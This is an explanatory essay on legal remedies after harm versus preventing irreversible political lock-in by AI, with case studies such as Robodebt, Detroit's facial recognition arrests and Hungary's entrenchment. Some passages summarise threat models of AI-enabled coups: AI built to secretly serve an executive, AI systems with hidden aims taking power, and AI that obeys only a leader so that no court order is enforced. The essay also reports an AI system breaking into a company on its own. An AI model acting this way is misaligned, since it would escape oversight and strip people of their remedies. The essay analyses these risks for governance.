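# Legal redress after harm and the prevention of irreversible lock-in by AI

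## Two ways to protect people from powerful institutions

Legal systems protect people in two ways from serious harm by the governments and large companies that have power over them. After a wrong has happened, a court can order the institution to stop, reverse its decision or pay, which lawyers call *ex post* protection. A rule can also limit the institution beforehand so that some wrongs are impossible, which they call *ex ante* protection. For example, a law that prevents a police force from acquiring a facial recognition system also prevents it from misusing one.

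Much of the argument over how to govern artificial intelligence involves the choice between preventing harm and responding after it happens. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) use this distinction to sort the available policies in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for US lawmakers. Licences, tests before release and limits on what a system can do apply before the harm, while duties to report incidents or take down content apply after it. Liability, the duty to compensate people one has injured, does both, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. They argue that prevention is worth more where harm is hard to reverse, but it requires lawmakers to predict the harm and may lead them to forbid a good deal that would have hurt nobody. Waiting lets a society learn from what goes wrong, but that is "cold comfort" to the people harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that a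 good system will need some of each. Hardly anyone in the debate denies this, but people disagree about how to balance the two.

### Remedies and safeguards

One of the two legal ideas behind protection after harm is *due process*, which requires the state to give notice, reasons and a fair hearing before, or soon after, it takes away someone's liberty or property. This requirement can cover welfare benefits. In *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), the federal judge Marcia Morales Howard held that Florida was violating due process by ending people's Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, without properly explaining why. The Miami Herald reported that Howard also barred the state from ending coverage on financial grounds until it sends adequate notices.

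An *effective remedy* lets the victim of a rights violation have the wrong judged, and then stopped, undone or compensated. A remedy may exist but be too slow or difficult to use to be effective. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) recounts how Marie Noon lost Medicaid coverage she was entitled to in 2025 because of an error in Michigan's benefits system, which the state took months to reverse. Although Noon is a former bank manager who is comfortable with computers, she wanted to give up several times. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that programming errors in the state's eligibility software had kept Medicaid from considering every ground on which people might qualify. The court wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the health care the law promises them.

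A *structural safeguard* is a preventive rule that divides power or limits what powerful institutions can technically do. It protects everyone at once, without a victim having to complain first. The independence of judges is an old example, and a police camera that cannot store faces would be a technical one.

*Entrenchment* means making a rule or a holder of power hard to remove through ordinary politics and law. It can be benign, as when constitutions deliberately entrench free speech. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, in which an important feature of society becomes very likely to persist for a very long time, whatever later generations want.

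### Who fears whom

Two loose groups of people bring these ideas to AI. *Rights advocates* are the civil liberties, digital rights and human rights organisations, and the scholars who share their approach. They most fear the state using AI to watch people, police them and decide who gets help. They do much of their work through the courts. In February 2020 a Dutch court ordered the government to halt SyRI, a program that combed through personal data to predict who would commit tax or benefits fraud. Human Rights Watch's *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) praised the judges for treating people who need social security as holders of rights and not as suspects. Rights advocates also worry about companies. Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, an essay by human rights advocates, objects to the concentration of power in a few corporations. It describes procedural rights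 as the bedrock of AI governance and calls for liability and remedies that courts and oversight bodies can enforce.

*Catastrophic-risk advocates* are people and organisations whose first concern is that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or a permanent seizure of power. They fear governments too, but also the companies that build AI and the AI systems themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use AI to take over a country. According to the paper, a chief executive could have AI systems build successors that secretly serve that executive, and armed forces might later buy them. Forethought also considers the possibility that the AI systems used in a plot have hidden aims of their own and take power themselves.

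Relations between the camps are poor. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, a statement by the digital rights organisation Access Now, argues that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" draw attention away from abuses already happening.

Rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates do not divide into supporters of courts and supporters of bans. Many rights groups demand bans in advance, for instance on live facial recognition, which checks the faces of passers-by against a database. In the same statement, Access Now calls on the United Nations and its members to prohibit AI uses that are incompatible with human rights law, such as biometric mass surveillance (identifying people in bulk by face or body) and predictive policing. The Just Security essayists have worked for "full prohibitions" on some surveillance tools. Curl and Rozenshtein note that some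 US cities have already forbidden their own agencies to use facial recognition at all.

People who worry about catastrophe also go to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, and the companies' own statements that their technology could one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists a consumer group and a child safety group as plaintiffs alongside the Alliance for Secure AI, so the camps overlap. The two kinds of protection overlap too, because the suit asks a court for an *injunction*, an order to do something or to stop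 doing it, before the worst harm has occurred. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who writes about catastrophic AI risk, puts more trust in the threat of damages and argues that liability is the most suitable tool for regulating AI.

### One wrong, two endings

Catastrophic-risk advocates doubt that courts are enough. To see why, suppose that a woman with a severe disability depends on a public benefit to pay for a carer. The benefits agency's AI system misreads a medical record and ends the payments. She finds a legal aid lawyer and sues. A judge hears both sides, finds the decision unlawful and orders the agency to restore the benefit. An official reads the order and restarts the payments.

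Something similar happened in Arkansas with an algorithm much simpler than modern AI. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using software to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, which nurses had previously set at their discretion. The people who later sued said their hours fell by 43 percent on average. Seven people filed suit on January 26, 2017, and twelve days later a judge temporarily barred the department from changing their hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). It agreed that the cuts threatened *irreparable harm*, meaning harm that a later payment could not make good, such as going without help to wash or dress.

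On May 14, 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm on anyone in the state until it had properly adopted the rule, because it had never given the public fair notice of the change. The department responded with an emergency rule that would have immediately reinstated the algorithm. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt of court for "deliberate and calculated disobedience", as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. But the department's resistance stayed within the legal system. Its lawyers argued at the hearing, it appealed, and when the judge told it to publish figures about the people it had assessed, it put them on its website.

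In Britain, the Court of Appeal also ordered the government in June 2020 to fix a flaw in the automated system behind Universal Credit, the country's main welfare payment, according to Human Rights Watch's *Court Corrects Flaw in UK's Automated Benefits System* (2020). The civil servants who then changed the system took it for granted that a court order binds them.

Now suppose that over several years the leader of the woman's country has replaced the staff of the benefits agency, and then the police, with AI systems that obey only the leader. The woman sues and wins, and the judge issues the same order as before. But the leader wants to keep the money, and there are no officials left to restart the payments. The judge can hold the agency in contempt, but the AI systems that would enforce the finding also obey the leader. The woman has had notice, reasons and a fair hearing, but neither she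 nor anyone else in the country has an effective remedy.

This version draws on Forethought's reasoning that even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, each of whom can refuse, stall, strike or talk to a journalist. That dependence spreads power through a society without anyone having planned it, and AI that could do all of their jobs would end it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and insists that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the judiciary, under pressure, lets the automation go ahead. The courts do get a chance to act, but it comes years before the order that nobody carries out. A leader who no longer needs human supporters might stay in power indefinitely, which is how a stolen benefit connects to lock-in.

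No government works like this in December 2026. Forethought said in its April 2025 report that the danger required AI far beyond what then existed. Systems would have to be better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and robots would have to be able to stand in for soldiers. AI has since advanced quickly. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, says that their abilities in AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In November 2026 it estimated that public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. AI agents have also hacked companies and government websites, and in July 2026 one of OpenAI's systems broke into another AI company on its own, Swenson reports.

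Welfare offices are using AI more modestly. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, and the department says its staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). British law treats full automation as the more serious case. Since February 5, 2026, when a machine alone uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone, that person has had a right to be told about it, to give their side, to have a human step in and to challenge the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these particular rights don't apply when a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if the AI's advice shaped the outcome. The current legal problem is therefore officials who rely too heavily on machines. A state without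 officials is still a projection, though it is less remote than it was twenty months ago.

### What the dispute is about

Both camps want some prevention, but they disagree about which preventive powers to support, what evidence would justify them, and who should hold them. A ban on police facial recognition takes a power away from the state, while requiring a company to get a licence before it trains a large AI model gives the state a new one. People who have spent their careers suing governments readily notice this difference.

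The two camps differ just as much in the evidence they use. Rights advocates mostly argue from documented injuries, as in Arkansas or the Netherlands. Forethought argues from an account of how AI could enable a coup, and insists that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can give real help to one. If this argument is right, a documented case would come too late, but if it is wrong, governments could gain lasting powers because of a speculative scenario. Both possibilities are worth taking seriously, and the fact that no such coup has happened does not settle which is true.

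The hardest part of prevention is deciding who should have the power to do it. Forethought wants governments to oversee AI companies more closely, although it lists heads of state among those likely to plot a coup. It therefore proposes dividing control over AI. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and AI companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power, but expects that some would be beyond any one person's control. Rights advocates have reason to be less hopeful about rules that governments write for themselves. Access Now complains that the European Union's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from its transparency requirements, and those are among the agencies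 that rights advocates most want to restrain.

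## What a legal remedy needs in order to work

Most governments have accepted a duty to provide a remedy when someone's rights are violated. Article 8 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone "the right to an effective remedy by the competent national tribunals" for violations of their fundamental rights. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) is, and its Article 2(3) sets out the duty in more detail. A state must provide an effective remedy even when the violators were acting as officials. It must have a competent authority decide each claim, work to make court remedies available, and enforce any remedy granted. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) also requires an effective remedy "before a national authority", which need not be a court.

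In the U.S. case *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice John Marshall adopted the maxim that where there is a legal right, there is also a legal remedy. President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but the next administration withheld the document Marbury needed to take office. Marshall found that Marbury had a right to the document and that the law gave him a remedy. But he held that the Supreme Court could not provide it because Marbury had brought his case to the wrong court, and Marbury never took office.

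### What remedies do besides pay

Compensation is the most familiar purpose of a remedy but sometimes the least important. In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the Australian government had wrongly claimed from her. The government agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. She was delighted anyway. "I've proven my innocence," she said in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. She had felt "so small and helpless next to the government", and the case forced it to answer her.

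A lawsuit can also establish facts, because each side may have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It can correct a rule for people who never sued, as when the Arkansas judge stopped the state from using its home care algorithm on anyone. The prospect of losing in court also gives institutions a reason to behave better.

### Seven conditions

For a remedy to do all of this, at least seven things have to be true:

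1. The victim knows about the harm and roughly what caused it.
2. The victim can identify who was responsible.
3. A court will hear the case.
4. The victim can obtain the evidence.
5. The judge is independent of both sides.
6. The losing side obeys the order.
7. Money or a reversal can make good the loss.

Knowledge, identification, evidence and a repairable loss depend mostly on the case, so they differ from victim to victim even within one country. An independent judge and a government that obeys court orders depend on the political system, and if a country loses them, nobody who might need to sue the government can rely on them. Whether a court will hear a claim can depend on either the case or the political system, because a particular plaintiff may lack standing, meaning a sufficient stake of their own, or a legislature may have closed the courts to a whole class of claims.

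AI mainly makes the conditions about the case harder to meet. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that opaque systems with many contributors leave victims with much less evidence than the companies they sue, which makes liability worse at compensating people and deterring harm. It can also be hard to identify the wrongdoer. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. A patient who receives dangerous advice could probably sue the local firm, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is also responsible. In a real case, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead. It was unclear who was legally responsible for the chatbot's output, which country's courts could hear the case and whose law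 they would apply.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In 2018 a shoplifter stole several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The city's police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an expired driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. He had been nowhere near the store. Officers put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video. A detective obtained an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how unreliable this evidence was. In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. This account comes from *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him.

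Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported. When the police gave him neither, he sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021. His lawyers obtained internal police documents and sworn testimony from city officials. According to the ACLU, this evidence clearly showed that Detroit had no facial recognition policy when it used the technology on Williams.

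The parties settled on June 28, 2024, almost four and a half years after the arrest. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). It also accepted new rules, described in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). Detroit police may no longer put someone in a lineup solely because of a facial recognition match, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a lineup. This is because the software picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a lineup is likely to choose that person, guilty or not. The police must also audit every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors about those that had no stronger evidence. The audit could help people who never learned that a match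 had led to their arrest. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Above all, Williams wanted the police to stop using facial recognition altogether, but he did not get that. The money also could not undo what his daughters saw. He told Michigan Public that he might still be in jail if the software had matched him to a carjacking or an attempted murder.

His lawsuit was almost two years old when Detroit police made a very similar mistake. In February 2023, a facial recognition search for a woman involved in a carjacking produced 73 candidates, which an investigator narrowed down to Porcha Woodruff. The victim then picked Woodruff's eight-year-old mug shot from a photo lineup. The officer in charge of the case realised they had the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. But the officer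 felt she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in detention and went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges stood until March 7. These details are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended her lawsuit on August 5.

Woodruff lost because she had not shown that the police lacked probable cause, or reasonable grounds, for the arrest, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). After the false match, a witness chose her photo, a prosecutor authorised the warrant and a magistrate signed it. Each step made the arrest look better founded than it was. Another victim of a false match in Detroit received $110,000 in August 2024, as Kamani (2026) records in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Three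 people sued the same police department over the same kind of error. One received $300,000, another received $110,000 and Woodruff received nothing.

The three cases are weak evidence that lawsuits deter. The police department says that after Williams's arrest it adopted a policy that a match was only a tip and could not by itself make someone a suspect. If so, neither that policy nor a pending lawsuit protected Woodruff. The settlement bans police from relying on a match plus a lineup, as they did in her case, but it came sixteen months after her arrest.

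### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year, so the system spread each person's income evenly across the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. The system would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year and flag A$13,000 as unreported.

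Before Robodebt, officials asked the employer or bank for the real figures if the person could not supply them, but under the scheme the person had to disprove the debt. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

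Many victims did not know about their debts. The government wrote to Amato at an address she had left almost three years before, according to *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. The government claimed she owed A$3,215.38, and she found out when it took her tax refund of more than A$1,700, almost a year after raising the debt. Officials checked her payslips only after she sued, and found an overpayment of A$1.48. Later documents indicated that the government had underpaid her by about A$480.

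Getting a court to rule was also difficult. Madeleine Masterton, Victoria Legal Aid's first client to challenge the system in the Federal Court, sued in February 2019 over a debt of A$3,725.04. Within a week the government had cut it to A$602.87. It later reduced the debt to zero and argued that the court had nothing left to decide. If courts accept this argument, a government can keep an unlawful system running by giving in to each person who sues. Victoria Legal Aid brought Amato's case in June, and the court never had to rule on the argument. In November, two weeks before Amato's hearing, the government told its staff to stop raising debts on averaged income alone. It then conceded that her debt was unlawful.

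Some victims had already won at the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. A government minister later said there had been at least 424 such tribunal rulings, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. But the welfare department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept using averages for other people, according to a public inquiry quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department also did not appeal. An appeal would have made the cases public, and without one, most people with similar debts had no way of learning that others had won.

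Compensation took much longer. Gordon Legal, a private law firm, filed a class action in November 2019, and in June 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the case received nothing from the settlement, because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and bank statements instead of averages. The judge, Bernard Murphy, saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought incompetence was usually a better explanation than conspiracy.

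That assessment no longer held after the public inquiry, a Royal Commission that reported in July 2023. The inquiry released many thousands of documents, many of which the government had not produced in the class action. The new evidence supported a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two victims sought to reopen the settlement, and the government agreed to a new one, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It provides up to A$475 million in further compensation, more than four times the original sum, which shows how much the missing evidence had affected the value of the victims' claims.

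About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the robodebt settlement, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment that might bring more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028. Someone who received one of the first debts in 2015 could therefore wait thirteen years for an individually assessed payment.

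The refunds gave people back what the government had taken, and the settlements pay something for the distress, but neither can do much for families in which someone died. The 2026 settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death, but it caps compensation for such an illness at A$50,000. The judge, Jonathan Beach, wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused. The litigation also did not punish anyone. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing a Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The commission did not refer them for criminal charges, a decision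 that one victim called "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's report of that title (2026).

Australia and the United States had independent judges throughout, and the defendants complied with their settlements. The delays and gaps came almost entirely from the conditions about the case.

### How remedies fail in ordinary times

Legal immunity is one reason that victims lose. In the United States, *qualified immunity* protects officials from paying damages unless earlier court decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unconstitutional. Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* reports on a man who sued over a wrongful robbery prosecution. The judge held that an officer was immune because the man could not point to a precedent that would have made it clear to every reasonable officer that the conduct was unlawful. This test is especially hard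 on the first victims of a new technology, who are the least likely to find a precedent. Suing the city instead is also difficult, because a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Detroit used this defence in the facial recognition case that it later settled for $110,000.

Immunity has limits, however. In May 2026 a federal appeals court refused to shield two former Detroit police officers from key claims by men who had been imprisoned for murder. The men had spent nearly twenty years in prison before courts threw out their convictions (Dorsey, 2026, *6th Circ. Keeps Detroit Cops In Wrongful Conviction Suit*).

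Secrecy can defeat a legal claim by keeping people from learning that they have one. Australian officials had legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention the problem, and the public could not see the Cabinet papers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that governments no longer be able to keep a document confidential just by calling it a Cabinet document. It also recommended that the new tribunal publish important welfare rulings and that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the commission's own recommendations for criminal and civil investigations stayed sealed until 2026, when the investigations were over.

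The third obstacle is cost. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover A$92, and only 1.1 percent of Robodebts ever went through a formal internal review. Gordon Legal took the class action on a no-win, no-fee basis and promised to cover the government's costs if the victims lost. Murphy thought the case would probably never have reached court if the firm had not taken that risk. The firm's reasonable costs came to A$8.4 million, and the second settlement sets aside up to A$60 million to work out who should get what. Even a victim who overcomes all these obstacles may find that a private wrongdoer cannot afford to pay.

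### Why rights advocates keep redress central

Rights advocates know these failures well because they often lose the cases, but they still have good reasons to put redress at the centre of AI governance. A court deals with something that has happened, and each side can test the other's evidence. Robodebt shows how a state can act without that discipline. It treated an assumption about people's incomes as proof and left them to refute it. Amato said her case showed "why you need all the facts before you can demand debt payments from people."

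Courts also treat people as individuals. The system used an average of Amato's income, while her lawyers could show what she had earned in six particular fortnights. Judges also have less discretion than most officials. They cannot choose whom to investigate and must wait for someone to bring a case, which is an advantage for people who fear the state. They must also give reasons for their decisions, which a higher court may overturn.

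Some people who share these values think redress is not enough. In *Against AI Half Measures*, the privacy scholars Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that "individual rights cannot solve structural, social problems". They draw on thirty years of privacy law, in which giving people control over their own data often served the companies that collected it. They want lawmakers to ban the most dangerous AI systems outright and to let people sue. Robodebt supports both proposals. Hundreds of individual victories in the tribunal did not stop the scheme. It ended after years of public criticism, when two women with free lawyers took the government to the Federal Court.

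Rights advocates also defend redress against legislatures. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI, which supporters said would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects objections from groups that included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, warned that people would be "left without redress" if, for example, an AI system denied them life-saving treatment. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the wording was broad enough to block lawsuits over deaths, discrimination and insurance denials if any kind of AI was involved. If it was right, Congress would have blocked those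 claims by an ordinary vote, without weakening judicial independence. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

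## What makes a political outcome irreversible

The moratorium that the Senate rejected might have kept many claims about AI out of court for ten years, but a later Congress could have repealed it at any time. Advocates focused on catastrophic risk worry about changes that no later legislature, court or electorate could undo.

Under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), an important feature of humanity's long-term future locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and much less afterwards, because far fewer possibilities still have a real chance. For example, a dozen forms of government might each have some chance of prevailing in the year 10,000. If a war left only one of them with a serious chance, the war would have locked in that form of government, even if the winners took another century to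 establish it.

To judge this uncertainty independently of what people happen to know, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what an observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours would predict. Nobody has such a record, so the claim that a government has locked in its power is a forecast. Nobody can certify that a dictatorship will last a million years the way a doctor can certify a death.

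The definition covers rulers who could change course but never will. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) described lock-in as key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change, without saying for whom. A dictator can always abdicate, so on a strict reading no dictatorship would count. The newer definition avoids this problem, but Finnveden and colleagues admit that it does not distinguish one person's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a good argument. Lock-in also does not have to be bad. They suggest that people might want to secure some basic human rights permanently, or to build an institution that only voting or moral reflection could change.

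### Permanent losses that leave the future open

In 1950 Britain hanged Timothy Evans for murdering his baby daughter. Three years later the police discovered that John Christie, a neighbour who had testified against him, was a serial killer. The Crown pardoned Evans in 1966. His death is a clear case of irreparable harm, but it did not lock Britain into any political outcome. The country could still investigate the case and admit the mistake, and Parliament suspended hanging for murder in 1965.

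Lock-in can also happen without anyone having been wronged, and so without an injured person who could sue. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a future in which independent groups leave Earth to settle space in different directions, and humanity permanently loses the ability to act together.

*Path dependence* is milder than irreversibility. It means that early choices affect later ones. Swedes drove on the left for generations, and each new road and bus made switching more expensive, but they switched in 1967. A constitutional clause can also be hard to change without being permanent. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, yet Americans added Prohibition in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Even a clause that forbids its own amendment lasts only as long as people obey it.

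Extinction is one kind of lock-in under this definition. Unlike other kinds, it leaves nobody to regret it. People could live under a locked-in government for millions of years, happily or not. Many catastrophic-risk advocates also regard extinction as uniquely permanent, but the philosopher William MacAskill disagrees. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If so, human extinction would mostly affect who occupies our part of the universe, and other events this century might matter for just as long.

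### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, which was enough to write a new constitution. He governed for sixteen years. Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) describes how Orbán gave loyalists terms of six, nine or twelve years in important offices so that they would outlast an election defeat. The president of the Constitutional Court, a founding member of Fidesz, had a term running to 2037. Orbán's constitution also contained a budget trap. Parliament had to pass a budget by March 31 each year with the consent of a three-member council appointed by his government. If two members refused, the country's president could dissolve parliament and call an election.

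In August 2025 MacAskill listed Hungary with Russia, China and others as countries whose leaders had succeeded in entrenching themselves. On April 12, 2026, Orbán's Fidesz party lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Fidesz had written electoral rules that favoured whichever party came first, assuming that it would always be Fidesz, and those rules now magnified its defeat. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) reports that 54 percent of the vote gave Fidesz almost 68 percent of the seats in 2022 and gave Tisza 70 percent in 2026. Turnout rose from about 70 percent to 79 percent between the two elections.

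Tisza used its two-thirds majority quickly. On July 13 parliament voted by 139 to 6 to amend the constitution and remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The amendment, which Sulyok reluctantly signed, also brought back a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended the terms of four of the fifteen.

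The new president, András Baka, is an example of how politics can reverse what a court could not. Orbán's government removed him as chief justice in 2011, three years before his term ended. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in 2014 that the government had violated his rights, according to ABC News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026), but the judgment did not give him his job back. Parliament elected him president in August 2026, and he now holds the power to dissolve parliament, which made the budget trap dangerous.

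Rights advocates dislike how Tisza did this. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned in June that the plans to remove President Sulyok and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), by three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had long criticised the old constitution, argues that Sulyok's removal could be justified but that the government barely tried to justify it. The public had five days to comment, according to the paper, and a single sentence under "miscellaneous" provisions removed the president. The amendment also bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from running again, which mostly affects the opposition, and it leaves in place provisions that restrict the rights of sexual minorities and criminalise homelessness. An essay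 on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026) defended the change as exceptional and temporary. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, will consider questions from Sulyok and the government on December 11 and 12, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026).

Hungarians cannot recover the sixteen years of Orbán's rule, or the careers and public money that many of them lost in that time. They could still replace the government, the president and the constitution, so his rule was entrenched but not locked in. The dispute over President Sulyok suggests a different danger, because a majority large enough to undo one party's entrenchment could also start to entrench itself.

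Repair has been harder in Poland, even though the Law and Justice party governed for only eight years, from 2015 to 2023. The party captured the public media, the prosecution service and the courts. A coalition that promised to restore them won narrowly in 2023 but lacked the votes to amend the constitution. The president, who must sign all laws, is an ally of Law and Justice, and the party's supporters still fill the Constitutional Tribunal. The Venice Commission also rejected the new government's first plans for the judiciary because they would have breached existing Polish law. In July 2026 Scheppele saw only modest gains in Poland. She expected Magyar to face deeper damage than the Poles had, yet he removed a hostile president within weeks. The size of the winning majority seems to have mattered more than how long the previous government had been in power.

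Some Poles who lost cases before politically chosen judges will never get a new hearing. But the judges' terms end, and voters can elect another parliament in 2027. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempts to recover from a slide into autocracy between 1900 and 2023, nearly 70 percent of which ended in democracy. But in the past thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture had another autocratic episode within five years. Those figures are discouraging for democrats, but they describe countries that keep moving between democracy and autocracy.

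### North Korea

North Korea comes closer to lock-in than any other modern state. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, passing power from father to son in 1994 and 2011. The regime survived the collapse of its Soviet patron and a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The famine's victims could get no remedy, and most North Koreans today can't get one either. For someone who lives their whole life under the Kims, it makes no practical difference whether the regime lasts another fifty years or another million.

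Whether a political outcome is irreversible makes a great difference to everyone born later. The well-informed observer in the definition would probably not expect the Kim family to still rule North Korea in the year 3000. Kim Jong Un will die, and each succession puts the regime at risk. His soldiers and prison guards are human, and more than 30,000 North Koreans have escaped to the South. The country also depends on China and has far richer rivals.

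### How AI could remove the causes of change

Hungarians could replace Orbán because officials counted the votes and the police and army accepted the result. Other regimes have ended when their rulers died, when foreign states intervened or when their own people revolted. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of these causes. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, without necessarily being smarter than people.

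A lasting institution must first preserve its goals. A written constitution preserves its drafters' words, but not how they would have judged problems they never imagined. An AI system that had learned their views in detail could act as a kind of permanent judge. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

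Digital copies of such a system can correct each other's errors. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The majority of three copies will then be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies. A meteorite strike could damage every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies around the world.

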